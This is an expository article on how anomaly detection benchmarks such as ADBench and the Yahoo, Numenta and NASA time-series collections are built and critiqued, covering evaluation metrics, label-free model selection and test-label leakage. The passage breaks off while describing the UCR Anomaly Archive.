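# Large Benchmark Suites for Anomaly Detection: How They Are Built, and Whether Private Test Labels and Leaderboards Prevent Overfitting

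## What an anomaly detection benchmark measures

Anomaly detection is the task of finding data points that depart from a dataset's normal pattern, such as a fraudulent payment among millions of honest ones or the first grinding of a worn bearing. Most researchers use "anomaly" and "outlier" interchangeably for such a point. A normal point is an inlier. Banks, factories, hospitals and network operators all use anomaly detection, and researchers have proposed dozens of algorithms for it. They compare these algorithms on benchmark suites, which are fixed collections of datasets with known anomalies, together with rules for scoring methods on them.

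### Detectors, and why they learn without labels

A detector is an algorithm that gives each data point a score for how anomalous it is. One of the simplest scores each point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the data, where k might be 5 or 50. Points close to many others get low scores, and isolated points get high ones. Whoever runs the detector can turn scores into alarms by picking a threshold. Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023), in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, note that the threshold can depend on how many people are free to investigate.

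That recipe uses no labels, which mark each point as an anomaly or an inlier. A spam filter learns from thousands of messages that people have already sorted, but anomaly detectors can rarely learn this way, because anomalies are scarce. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015), they typically make up between 0.01% and 1% of the data, and in many security applications perhaps one point in 100,000 or fewer. The few known examples are also a poor guide to the next one, since attackers change their methods, machines break in new ways, and cancer is many different diseases.

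Most detectors learn what normal data looks like and flag whatever deviates from it. Goldstein and Uchida (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data*, describe two common setups. The detector either trains on inliers alone and then scores new points, or it receives an unlabelled dataset that includes anomalies and scores that same dataset. The first setup is generally easier because no anomalies distort the detector's estimate of what is normal, as Marques, Swersky and colleagues explain in *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* (2023). In the second, the true normal pattern would reveal the anomalies, but estimating that pattern well requires knowing which points to leave out.

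Comparing detectors, however, requires labels. If two detectors rank the same thousand payments differently, we need to know which payments were fraudulent to tell which ranking is better. The labels are used only to score the rankings, not to train the detectors.

Benchmark builders get these labels in a few ways. An expert can label real anomalies, which Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) call the ideal case in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. A program can generate artificial anomalies, but these may look nothing like real ones. Or the builders can take a dataset made for classification, call one class normal and treat the others as anomalous. This one-vs-rest conversion takes little work and is very common, but the resulting "anomaly" may be just an ordinary handwritten 7 in a collection of 3s.

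### Kinds of anomaly

A semantic anomaly is anomalous because of what it represents, such as a fraud or a machine fault, while a statistical outlier differs from the bulk of the data, whatever it represents. A data point can be either one without being the other. If a thief uses a stolen card to buy groceries at the owner's usual shop for the usual amount, the purchase is a semantic anomaly but not a statistical outlier. When the owner buys a grand piano, the purchase is a statistical outlier even though it is legitimate.

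Users of anomaly detectors mostly care about semantic anomalies, but detectors can only measure whether a point is statistically unusual. Emmott and colleagues state the field's working assumption: "we look for statistical outliers and hope that those outliers are anomalies." How often the outliers are anomalies depends partly on how the data are represented. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a dog among pictures of cats, where one white cat is closer to the dog, pixel by pixel, than to the other cats.

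Statistical outliers can also be global or local. Suppose a factory logs temperatures from two machines, one of which stays between 20.0 and 20.5°C while the other swings between 60 and 90°C. A reading of 300°C is a global outlier because it is far from all the other readings. A reading of 23°C is a local outlier because it is only 2.5 degrees from the nearest normal reading, but the normal readings near it differ by just tenths of a degree. The nearest-neighbour detector described above easily finds the first outlier but is liable to miss the second, because readings on the hot machine may also be 2.5 degrees from their nearest neighbours. Goldstein and Uchida go further and say it cannot detect local anomalies. Methods designed for local anomalies compare the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark suite for tabular data, creates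 artificial local anomalies by keeping the cluster centres of the normal data and multiplying the spread (the covariance) by five.

The definition of "local" is not entirely settled. Olteanu and colleagues point out an apparent paradox. If a point differs from the points closest to it, it should differ from all the others too, so every local outlier should also be global. The solution is to choose the neighbours with one measure and judge the difference with another, such as density.

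A subspace outlier is unusual in only some of its features (columns of the table). Suppose a hospital table has forty columns, and one patient is four years old and 180 cm tall. Each value is ordinary among patients, and the other thirty-eight may be too, but the combination of age and height is not. The method in *Local Subspace-Based Outlier Detection using Global Neighbourhoods* (2016) reports each outlier with the features in which it differs from its neighbours. A detector that adds up distances over all forty columns can easily miss the unusual combination of age and height. The mix of anomaly types in a suite therefore strongly affects which detector scores best on it.

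### AUROC and AUPRC

The most common measure of a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random inlier, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5, however rare the anomalies are. (Many papers multiply by 100 and speak of points.)

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures the quality of the alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are real anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the alarms catch. Lowering the alarm threshold step by step traces the curve. The usual estimate of AUPRC is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each anomaly's position in the ranking. Random guessing scores roughly the share of anomalies in the data, so an AUPRC of 0.2 can be excellent when anomalies are rare and poor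 when they are common.

The two can differ widely. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 points, 10 of them anomalies, and a detector ranks 50 inliers first, then the 10 anomalies, then the other 940 inliers.

- Each anomaly beats 940 of the 990 inliers, so AUROC is 940/990, or about 0.95.
- The first anomaly sits at rank 51, where precision is 1/51. The second has precision 2/52, and so on to 10/60 for the last. The average of the ten fractions is about 0.10.

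A fraud detector can have an AUROC of 0.95 on about 1,000 files, ten of them fraudulent, and still rank 50 innocent files above every fraudulent one. An analyst working down the list would have to open 60 files to find all ten frauds, and an office that can handle 50 files a day would find none on the first day. The detector is still useful, since an analyst opening files in random order would need to open about 910, on average, to find all ten. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, gives a similar example with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

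Ruff and colleagues recommend AUPRC for highly imbalanced test sets, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that it is the better measure when anomalies are rare. They prove that both measures can be written as one minus an average of false-alarm rates, taken at the score of each anomaly. AUROC weighs these rates equally. AUPRC divides each one by the fraction of all points that score higher, so a false alarm near the top of the ranking lowers AUPRC far more than one further down. They argue that the choice between the measures should depend on how serious different mistakes are, not on rarity alone.

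Suppose a second detector ranks five of the ten anomalies at the very top, then 100 inliers, then the other five anomalies. Its AUROC is also 0.95, because on average 50 inliers still rank above each anomaly, but its average precision is about 0.54. An analyst with time for five files would much prefer this detector. A hospital that must not miss a single patient might prefer the first, because it finds all ten anomalies in the top 60 files, while the second needs 110. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It matches AUPRC to uses where false alarms are a serious problem, such as intrusion detection, and AUROC to uses where a missed anomaly is the main danger, such as diagnosis. McDermott and colleagues have the stronger theoretical argument. But in many applications a person with limited time has to check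 the alarms, and there a high AUROC alone is weak evidence that a detector is good.

### Choosing settings without anomalies

Every detector has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen by the user rather than learned from the data, such as the k of the nearest-neighbour detector. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) got 297 candidates from eight well-known detectors by giving each a reasonable range of settings. Neural networks learn in many passes over the data, and a checkpoint is the saved state of the network at one moment of training. Detection can get better or worse from one checkpoint to the next, so someone also has to choose which one to keep.

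In machine learning, researchers typically make such decisions by splitting the data into three parts. They use training data to fit the method, validation data to choose among settings and checkpoints, and test data once at the end to get an unbiased score. In a worked example on thyroid disease, Ruff and colleagues split 3,772 patient records 60:10:30 and keep the share of anomalies equal in each part. With only 93 anomalies, that leaves about nine for validation and 28 for the test, which is not many to base a choice on.

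The problem is harder when only inliers are available before the test. The validation data then contain no anomalies, so AUROC, which compares anomalies with inliers, cannot be computed. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) calls the lack of labels "a major roadblock" to putting detectors to use.

There are ways to choose a detector without labelled examples of real faults. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), on faults in the interior sound of electric cars, describes several for detectors that compress a recording and then try to rebuild it. One is to pick the network that rebuilds healthy recordings most faithfully, but this doesn't show whether it will rebuild faulty recordings badly, and detection depends on that difference. Another is to plant synthetic anomalies in the validation data, which works to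 the extent that real faults resemble the planted ones. Ma and colleagues ran seven label-free selection strategies on 39 datasets. The three that researchers had designed for the purpose did no better, statistically, than picking a candidate at random. The other four, which look for agreement among the candidates, beat random choice but did not beat Isolation Forest, a popular detector, used on its own.

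Label-free selection has done somewhat better in more recent work. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) tested it on machine recordings from the DCASE sound-recognition challenges of 2022 to 2025. A rule based only on how much the scores of normal recordings vary beat random choice by 2.4 percentage points. The best rules based on artificial anomalies even beat a rule that picked the system with the highest score on real labelled anomalies from related machines. So label-free selection can help, at least for sound. But all of these methods tune by a proxy, because without labelled anomalies there is no legitimate way to tune by the score that the benchmark will report.

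In a public benchmark, the test labels come in the same download as the data. A researcher who trains a network for hundreds of passes, with no principled rule for when to stop, can compute the test AUROC after each pass and keep the best checkpoint. The researcher can still truthfully report that the detector trained only on normal data. They may not intend to cheat, since standard practice is also to keep the checkpoint that scores best on labelled data, but with validation labels instead of test labels. Lu and Yan (2026) report in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* that selecting checkpoints on test labels raised AUROC by an average of 5.12 points across twelve graph detectors.

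### Hidden labels and what can still go wrong

The obvious remedy is to keep the test labels private. The benchmark's organisers release the test data without the correct answers, and participants submit their detectors' scores to an evaluation server, which compares them with the hidden answers and returns a result. The results usually go on a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by benchmark score. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme for 200 of its 2,446 tabular datasets.

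No one can read private labels, but each score a benchmark returns still reveals a little about them. A team that submits thirty versions of a detector and keeps the best has used the hidden labels to choose it. Adaptive overfitting occurs when repeatedly using test scores to choose or change a method produces gains on that test set that do not carry over to fresh data. Evidence from large public test sets suggests that these gains are smaller than one might expect.

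Contamination is the presence of test data or its answers in a model's training data. It matters most for models that train on huge collections from the web, where a public benchmark may be lying about in several copies. (Anomaly detection has an older use of the word, for undetected anomalies among supposedly normal training data, which is a different problem.)

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best methods, and keeping test labels private does not prevent this. Ding and colleagues name three *ADBench* datasets, BreastW, Thyroid and Fraud, on which most algorithms reach an AUROC above 0.90. They regard the remaining differences on these datasets as a source of noise in the evaluation.

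## ADBench: 57 datasets that became the standard for tables

Most tables in anomaly detection benchmarks began as classification datasets. Wine, a typical example, contains 13 chemical measurements of Italian wines from three grape varieties, and the original task was to tell the varieties apart. The version in ODDS, an online library of outlier datasets, treats two varieties as normal and makes the third rare by removing all but ten of its wines, which serve as the anomalies.

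Researchers accept this because data from real applications, such as records of insider attacks, are often confidential, and artificial data may be unrealistic. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data*, argued that inliers and anomalies should come from different real processes, so that the anomalies are not just the extreme values of the normal data. They also wanted the datasets to vary in known ways, and wanted many of them because algorithms developed on a few may work only on those.

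### Thousands of benchmarks from 19 datasets

They started with the UCI repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. To avoid choosing datasets by preference, they took every one that met fixed criteria: at least 1,000 rows, at most 200 features, numeric values and no time series. They then split each of the 19 resulting datasets into candidate inliers and candidate anomalies.

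If a dataset has two classes, the smaller one supplies the anomalies. If it has a numerical target, such as the strength of concrete, they split the data at the median target value. If it has many classes, they look for a split that is hard to learn. They train a classifier, measure how often it confuses each pair of classes, and connect the most easily confused classes in a tree. Then they colour the tree with two colours so that connected classes differ, and use one colour as inliers and the other as anomalies. If the classifier often mistakes O for Q, for instance, one letter will probably be an inlier and the other an anomaly.

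They drew 4,369 benchmark datasets from these pools in 2013. In the larger study of 2015, Emmott and colleagues drew 25,685 and controlled four properties:

- Point difficulty is how easily a point passes for a member of the other group. A classifier that has seen all the labels estimates this probability for each point, and the dataset's difficulty is the average. At the hardest level the average is at least 0.5, so even a method with every label mostly gets it wrong.
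- Anomaly frequency runs from 0.1% to 10% of the data.
- Clustering compares the spread of the inliers with the spread of the anomalies. Tightly packed anomalies are hard to find because they have close neighbours, namely each other.
- Feature relevance falls as the researchers add noise columns. Each noise column draws its values at random from a real column, so it looks realistic but carries no information. They add columns until the average distance between points has grown by a factor of 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, so doubling it takes a table from 10 columns to about 40.

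Emmott and colleagues ran eight detectors on every dataset and first checked whether each one beat a random ranking, at a strict significance level of 0.001. Measured by AUROC, all eight failed on 41% of the datasets. Some of these failures were expected because the researchers had deliberately included extreme settings. But all eight also failed on 97% of the datasets made from one source, Yeast, and the researchers recommended that nobody use Yeast again.

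They then fitted a regression that predicts AUROC, on a log-odds scale, from the source dataset, the detector and the four properties. It explained 50% of the variance. Leaving out the detector lowered this by 5 percentage points, leaving out all four properties by 18, and leaving out the source dataset by 24. For average precision (relative to chance), the four properties mattered most, at 40 points, and the detector again mattered least, at 4.

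The choice of datasets can therefore decide which detector wins. Isolation Forest, which cuts the data at random and flags points that a few cuts isolate, did best overall, with a typical AUROC of about 0.75. But on datasets without noise columns, a method that estimates the density of the data around each point scored 0.81 to Isolation Forest's 0.79. With the most noise columns, Isolation Forest led by 0.69 to 0.63. The researchers also showed how one could rig the comparison. When they used only four of the 19 sources, which they describe as "selected for dubious reasons", one detector won by AUROC and another by average precision, and neither was Isolation Forest.

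They also tried a trivial detector that scores each point by its distance from the mean of the data. Isolation Forest's AUROC was typically only about 11% higher, and two of the eight detectors did worse than the trivial one.

### What ADBench contains

Two smaller collections of ready-made datasets appeared in 2016. Rayana gathered data from many research groups in *ODDS Library* (2016), which contains 31 datasets by Ding and colleagues' count. The DAMI collection has 23 and accompanies *On the Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2016), a comparison of 12 detection methods. DAMI offers most datasets in several variants, such as with or without duplicate rows. The *Supplementary Material* by Campos, Zimek and colleagues (2016) includes a version of the Wilt dataset in which the anomalies are diseased trees, which make up 93 of the 4,655 objects.

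The same dataset name can therefore refer to different tasks. Yeast has 64 anomalies among 1,364 rows (about 5%) in ODDS, but 507 among 1,484 (34%) in *ADBench*.

Han, Hu and colleagues built *ADBench* in 2022, largely by merging the earlier collections, and 47 of its 57 datasets already existed. Ding and colleagues trace 26 datasets to ODDS, 19 to DAMI and 11 to Emmott and colleagues, though these groups evidently overlap. The smallest dataset has 80 rows and the largest has 619,326. The median share of anomalies is 5%.

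The other ten datasets come from images and text. ADBench turns them into tables by passing each image or text through a pretrained neural network and using the numbers from a late layer, called an embedding, as features. Each image becomes a row of 512 numbers, and each text becomes a row of 768. In some of these datasets, one class is normal and the others are anomalous, reduced to 5% of the data. In Imdb, a collection of reviews, the negative reviews are the anomalies.

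*ADBench* compares 30 algorithms, which differ in how many labels they get:

- 14 unsupervised detectors get none.
- Seven semi-supervised detectors mostly learn from a few labelled anomalies and treat everything else as unlabelled. (Elsewhere "semi-supervised" often means training on inliers alone, and one of the seven works that way.)
- Nine supervised algorithms are ordinary classifiers.

ADBench trains each algorithm on 70% of the data, with its default hyperparameters, and scores it on the other 30%. The share of training anomalies with labels ranges from 1% to 100%. For most datasets, the builders repeated this three times and averaged the results. Including additional tests, they ran 98,436 experiments.

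### What the experiments found

None of the 14 unsupervised detectors was significantly better than the rest across the 57 datasets. Two neural-network detectors, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did worse than much simpler methods. *ADBench* attributes this to the difficulty of tuning these two detectors without labels.

Although no detector wins overall, their scores differ greatly on individual datasets. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on seven of these datasets. KNN is the nearest-neighbour detector from the previous section, and LOF (Local Outlier Factor) is one of the density-based methods for local anomalies.

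| Dataset | Isolation Forest | KNN | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Http | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Vowels | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Fraud | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Satimage-2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Satellite | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Speech | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Vertebral | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On Http, a dataset of web connections, Isolation Forest is almost perfect, while KNN ranks nearly every anomaly below nearly every inlier. This is probably because the 2,211 anomalies are almost identical, so each has many close neighbours.

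Most semi-supervised detectors beat the best unsupervised one with labels for only 1% of the training anomalies, while most supervised detectors needed 10%. With 1% labelled, the median AUROC was 0.76 for semi-supervised detectors and 0.61 for supervised ones. With 5%, it was 0.81 and 0.73. However, the random split favours methods that use labels, because the test anomalies are of the same kinds as the labelled ones. A bank that trains a detector on last year's frauds may face new kinds this year.

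Real datasets mix several types of anomaly, so *ADBench* also tests each type separately. For each of the 47 older datasets, the builders discarded the original anomalies, fitted a model to the inliers, and generated new inliers together with one type of anomaly. Besides the local anomalies described earlier, there are three other types. Global anomalies take random values from a range about 10% wider than that of the data. Dependency anomalies have ordinary values in each column but lack the usual relations between columns, like the four-year-old patient who is 180 cm tall. Clustered anomalies form their own group, whose average is five times that of the normal data.

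In these tests, LOF was significantly better than the other unsupervised detectors on local anomalies, and KNN was on global ones, but LOF did poorly on clustered anomalies. For local, global and dependency anomalies, most algorithms that used labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector for that type, so knowing what kind of anomaly to expect can help more than having labelled examples. Clustered anomalies were the exception, presumably because a few labelled members of a cluster resemble all the others. Some of these results follow almost directly from how the anomalies were generated. Global anomalies are scattered well away from the data, and KNN detects such points because it measures the distance to their nearest neighbours.

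Finally, the builders damaged the data in three ways. When they repeated each anomaly up to six times, the AUROC of unsupervised detectors fell by a median of 16%, while that of algorithms that use labels hardly changed. When they made up to half of the features irrelevant, unsupervised and semi-supervised detectors lost up to 10%, and supervised ones lost at most about 5%. When they flipped 5% of the labels, the algorithms that use labels lost less than 2%.

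### The critique of 2026

Ding and colleagues call *ADBench* the field's de facto standard, and they published a long critique of it along with their rival benchmark, *MacrOData*. They have an interest in finding fault with *ADBench*, but readers can check most of their points against its tables.

They object first to near-duplicates, which give some kinds of data extra weight in any average. Satellite and Satimage-2 both have 36 features, and Cardio and Cardiotocography both have 21 and come from the same source. They also list BreastW and Mammography as a pair, which looks like a mistake, since BreastW has 683 rows and nine features while Mammography has 11,183 rows and six. They also write that Thyroid has five features instead of the original six, but *ADBench* lists six.

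Near-duplicate datasets can produce different results. Anomalies make up 32% of Satellite but only 1.2% of Satimage-2, and Isolation Forest scores 0.70 on Satellite and 0.99 on Satimage-2. However, including such pairs does give too much weight to satellite images and heart recordings.

Another complaint is that *ADBench* includes embedded images and texts. A single coordinate of an embedding usually has no meaning by itself, unlike a column in an ordinary table, such as age or blood pressure. The score also depends on the network that made the embedding, not just on the detector. Without the embeddings, however, *ADBench* has few tables with many features. Nearly half of its datasets have fewer than 20 features, which favours methods that struggle in high dimensions.

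Ding and colleagues also find many of the datasets too easy or too hard. On Fraud, one of the easy ones, the two best unsupervised detectors differ by less than 0.001. The hard ones include Yeast, Vertebral, Speech and Imdb. On Speech, all 14 unsupervised detectors score between 0.50 and 0.56. On Vertebral, 13 of the 14 score below 0.5, which means they tend to rank anomalies as more normal than inliers. Emmott and colleagues advised against using Yeast seven years before *ADBench* included it, though *ADBench* uses a different version.

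### Ten anomalous wines

Wine has another problem. Ding and colleagues call it statistically unreliable because it has only ten anomalies, and we can work out how unreliable. Suppose a detector gets an AUROC of 0.8 on the 10 anomalies and 119 inliers. Had the same process produced ten other anomalous wines, the result would have been somewhat different. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 estimates the size of this variation. For an AUROC of A, with a anomalies and n inliers, the variance is approximately

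[A(1 − A) + (a − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (a × n)

Here Q₁ is the probability that two random anomalies both score higher than a random inlier, and Q₂ is the probability that one random anomaly scores higher than two random inliers. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A). For Wine:

- Q₁ is 0.8/1.2, or 0.667, and Q₂ is 1.28/1.8, or 0.711.
- The three terms in the brackets are 0.16, 9 × 0.0267 = 0.24, and 118 × 0.0711 = 8.39. They add up to 8.79.
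- Dividing by 10 × 119 gives a variance of 0.0074, and the square root gives a standard error of about 0.09.

A rough 95% interval therefore runs from 0.63 to 0.97, which could mean a weak detector or an excellent one. More inliers would hardly help, because even with unlimited normal wines the standard error would still be 0.08. With 100 anomalies it would be 0.03.

*ADBench* enlarges its small datasets to 1,000 rows by resampling, but copies of the same ten wines add no new information. The standard error is also larger than calculated, because only 30% of the data are used for testing. With three anomalies and 36 inliers, it would be about 0.16.

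Detectors tested on the same data share some of the sampling error, so the difference between their scores can be more certain than either score. Averaging across datasets also reduces the error. If all 57 datasets were as small as Wine, sampling error would still give the mean AUROC over the whole suite a standard error of only about 0.012. A lead of 0.05 on Wine alone is very weak evidence that one detector is better, but the same average lead across the suite may well be real, at least for these 57 datasets.

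### Why nearest neighbours do so well

As part of their critique in *MacrOData*, Ding and colleagues explain why three very different detectors perform similarly on *ADBench*. Livernoche and colleagues introduced Diffusion Time Estimation (DTE), which is based on the mathematics behind image generators, in 2024. It beat 23 other methods on *ADBench*, and KNN, a method from 2000, came second. FoMo-0D, a neural network introduced in 2025, scores new tables without further training. It did about as well as KNN, although its developers had trained it only on artificial data.

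Diffusion adds random Gaussian noise to a data point in many small steps. The total variance of the noise, σ², grows with the number of steps. DTE assumes that a point x started as one of the normal points and estimates how much noise was added to produce x. The higher the estimate, the more anomalous the point.

1. Treat every data point x₀ as an equally likely start, and every noise level as equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noise level σ² given x is then proportional to σ^(−d) × Σ exp(−‖x − x₀‖² / 2σ²). Here d is the number of features, ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance from x to x₀, and the sum runs over all the data points.
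2. The exponential shrinks very quickly with distance, so the nearest data point contributes most of the sum. Keeping only that term leaves σ^(−d) × exp(−m / 2σ²), where m is the squared distance from x to its nearest neighbour.
3. This expression is largest when σ² = m/d. Since d is the same for every point in the table, the estimated noise depends only on m. A point twice as far from its nearest neighbour gets four times the noise.
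4. At high noise levels many data points contribute to the sum, and a single neighbour is a poor substitute for them. The version called DTE-NP therefore replaces m with the average squared distance to the k nearest neighbours.

DTE-NP thus ranks points by their average squared distance to their nearest neighbours, which is a classical anomaly score. AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the ranking, so the diffusion theory does not affect the result. KNN differs slightly because it uses only the distance to the k-th neighbour. For example, with k = 3, a point with neighbours at distances 1, 1 and 4 scores 4 under KNN and 6 under DTE-NP, while a point with neighbours at 2, 3 and 3 scores 3 and 7.3. The first point therefore ranks as more anomalous under KNN and less anomalous under DTE-NP. On most data the two rankings will be much alike.

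FoMo-0D reaches a similar result through training. Its developers generated artificial tables whose inliers come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. They drew outliers from the same clusters with inflated variances, keeping only points outside the region that holds 90% of the original mixture. The network therefore learned to recognise points that look like inliers with too much Gaussian noise. Across all 57 datasets, FoMo-0D did not differ significantly from KNN (p = 0.11), but DTE-NP was significantly better than FoMo-0D (p = 0.02). On tables with at most 100 features, the range it was trained on, FoMo-0D was not significantly worse than either.

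Ding and colleagues conclude that the anomalies in *ADBench* are mostly global outliers that resemble Gaussian noise. If so, a detector could rank first and still be bad at finding local or subspace outliers.

But they inferred this from which methods win and did not examine the anomalies themselves. KNN does not assume Gaussian noise, and it does well whenever anomalies lie further from their neighbours than inliers do, whatever the reason. FoMo-0D was trained on outliers with extra variance only in random subsets of the features, so its success is weak evidence that the anomalies stand out in all features. The ranking also depends on the experiment. In the original *ADBench* results, where the training data contain anomalies, the best unsupervised detector on average was CBLOF, a cluster-based method, and KNN had no significant lead. Many of the anomalies are probably global, but there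 is less support for the claim that they look Gaussian.

### One average or many scenarios

Röchner and colleagues provide separate evidence that the anomalies in *ADBench* are easy to describe. They wrote a deliberately crude detector, Quantiles, which scores a point by the fraction of its features that fall below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. Trained on inliers only, Quantiles ranked second of five methods on *ADBench*, behind DTE and slightly ahead of three more elaborate detectors. None of its differences from the other four was significant. Yet Quantiles can't find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of the anomaly's individual values is extreme.

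They conclude that a single average over all applications is the wrong target. An intensive care unit needs alarms in real time and must not miss an emergency. Someone cleaning a medical database can wait overnight for results, and would rather see ten different kinds of error than a hundred copies of one. A detector that is best on average may suit neither, and an average can hide that a new method is much better for one of them.

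They propose benchmarking by scenario instead. A scenario is a group of applications that make the same technical demands, such as the type of data, the type and frequency of anomalies, the speed required, and the relative harm of false alarms and misses. Applications from different fields could share a scenario, such as quality control in medical databases and the search for new objects in astronomy. To limit the number of scenarios, each would have to cover a minimum number of applications, and researchers would consider merging scenarios in which algorithms perform alike.

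There is good evidence that such distinctions matter. *ADBench* found no overall winner among unsupervised detectors but clear winners for local and for global anomalies. Emmott and colleagues got a different winner when they removed the noise columns.

The case for a general benchmark is still strong. Röchner and colleagues discuss the worry that scenarios would split the field into niches with no common reference point, and that with more objectives, every new algorithm could be best at something. They reply that the scenario should determine the objective before anyone tests an algorithm, and that papers can still report the usual overall results. This works only if somebody fixes the scenarios in advance and researchers can't choose among them without disclosing it.

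A harder problem is that users often don't know which scenario they are in. A hospital knows how fast it needs an alarm, but it may not know whether next year's anomalies will be local, global or clustered. Performance over a wide range of anomalies is a sensible guide for such a user. Evaluating by scenario also takes a lot of data. Dividing 57 datasets among six scenarios would leave an average of fewer than ten in each, and some of those datasets would be as small as Wine.

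The success of Quantiles shows that *ADBench* contains too few anomalies of the kind Quantiles misses. A general suite with more of them would have exposed this weakness and still produced a single average. The result therefore counts more directly against the selection of datasets, which Ding and colleagues also criticise, than against averaging.

It is probably better to use a large common suite and break the results down by properties that its builders set in advance. *MacrOData* partly does this, since its datasets carry descriptive tags. Röchner and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *MacrOData*, think the tags are too coarse. A bank that knows a table has more than 20 features, or that a language model classified it as "Science", still can't tell whether its anomalies behave like fraud.

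## Time-series benchmarks: flawed labels and generous scoring

The order of measurements matters in a time series, such as a heartbeat recording or the load on a web server, unlike in an *ADBench* table, whose rows have no order. An anomaly in a time series may be a single spike or a stretch of hundreds of points. A series is univariate if it records one quantity and multivariate if it records several.

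By 2020 most researchers tested their time-series detectors on a few public collections. The most popular came from Yahoo, the software company Numenta, and NASA, and another contained readings from a large internet company's servers. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (Wu and Keogh, 2020) argues that most of the series in these collections have at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's recent progress may therefore be illusory.

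### Four flaws

Wu and Keogh call a series trivial if one line of MATLAB code can find its anomalies. The line may use only basic operations such as a mean or a maximum, not a ready-made clustering or classification function. For Yahoo, they flagged a point x_t when it jumped too far from the point before it:

|x_t − x_(t−1)| > u × m + c × s + b

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps within a window of k points, u is either 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. A variant keeps the sign of the jump. One-liners of this kind solved 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86%. A fixed threshold b was enough for 193 of them. In the part of the collection that holds real traffic, one-liners solved 66% of the series.

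Wu and Keogh used the labels to search for the best k, c and b separately for each series. A detector running on new data has no labels to tune on, so we can't compare the 86% directly with a detector's score. But it does show that describing most of these anomalies doesn't require a neural network. NASA's spacecraft data are no harder. In about half of the cases the anomaly differs from the normal values by orders of magnitude, and Wu and Keogh consider perhaps 10% of the series mildly challenging.

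Anomalies are also often unrealistically dense. In three NASA series, one anomaly covers more than half of the test data, and in a dozen or so others, one covers at least a third. One of the server series has 21 anomalies in a short region. Such density makes anomaly detection hard to distinguish from ordinary classification and makes scores hard to interpret. Wu and Keogh imagine a pump that weakens over ten days and spoils a batch each night. Two detectors could each find one of the ten anomalies, but the one that catches the first night's could save all ten batches, while the one that catches the last night's could save only one.

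Many labels also look wrong. Wu and Keogh don't estimate what share of them are, but they found apparent errors in all of the collections. In one Yahoo series, a sudden drop is labelled an anomaly while an almost identical drop is not. In a series from NASA's Mars rover, the signal freezes three times, but only one freeze is labelled. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh attribute the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks changing on the same day. They also found at least seven other events that deserve a label equally, including Independence Day and the protests over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found only those events would get no credit, and its detections would count as false alarms. Wu and Keogh concede that the labellers may have had information that outsiders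 lack, but it is hard to think of any that would justify labelling only one of the rover's three freezes.

Finally, many anomalies come near the end of the series, because machines often run until they fail and recording then stops. Wu and Keogh show in a plot that the last anomalies in Yahoo's real-traffic series cluster towards the end, though they give no percentage. A detector that ignored the data and always flagged the final point would do well on such series.

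### Why private labels would not have helped

If Yahoo, Numenta and NASA had kept their labels on evaluation servers, researchers would have found it harder to search for the best one-liner, but the flaws in the data would have remained. The spikes would have been just as large and as easy to see in a plot, and a series that was half anomalous would still have been half anomalous. Participants could also have guessed from their knowledge of machines that the anomaly comes last, without seeing any labels.

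Keeping the labels private would probably have made the problem of wrong labels worse. Wu and Keogh found the errors by plotting the public labels against the data. With private labels, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing them, and the server would have gone on penalising detectors for finding the Garner protests. Private labels can stop researchers from fitting a detector to the answers, but the problems here were that the data were too easy and some of the labels were wrong.

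### The UCR Anomaly Archive

Wu and Keogh recommended that researchers abandon all of these collections, and they built a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, named after the University of California, Riverside. It has 250 univariate series from fields such as medicine, industry and entomology. Each begins with normal data for training and has exactly one anomaly in the rest. The detector only has to name the most likely location, which is either right or wrong, so the overall score is simply the share of series it gets right. In a typical series the anomaly is about 100 points long and makes up 0.34% of the data, according to Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*

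To avoid relying on their own tastes, Wu and Keogh asked for datasets on social media and wrote to hundreds of research groups. They received none, so they made the series themselves, in two main ways:

- They used a second recording to confirm a natural anomaly. In one series, the anomaly is a subtle irregularity in a patient's pulse. An electrocardiogram taken at the same time shows an abnormal heartbeat there and nowhere else.
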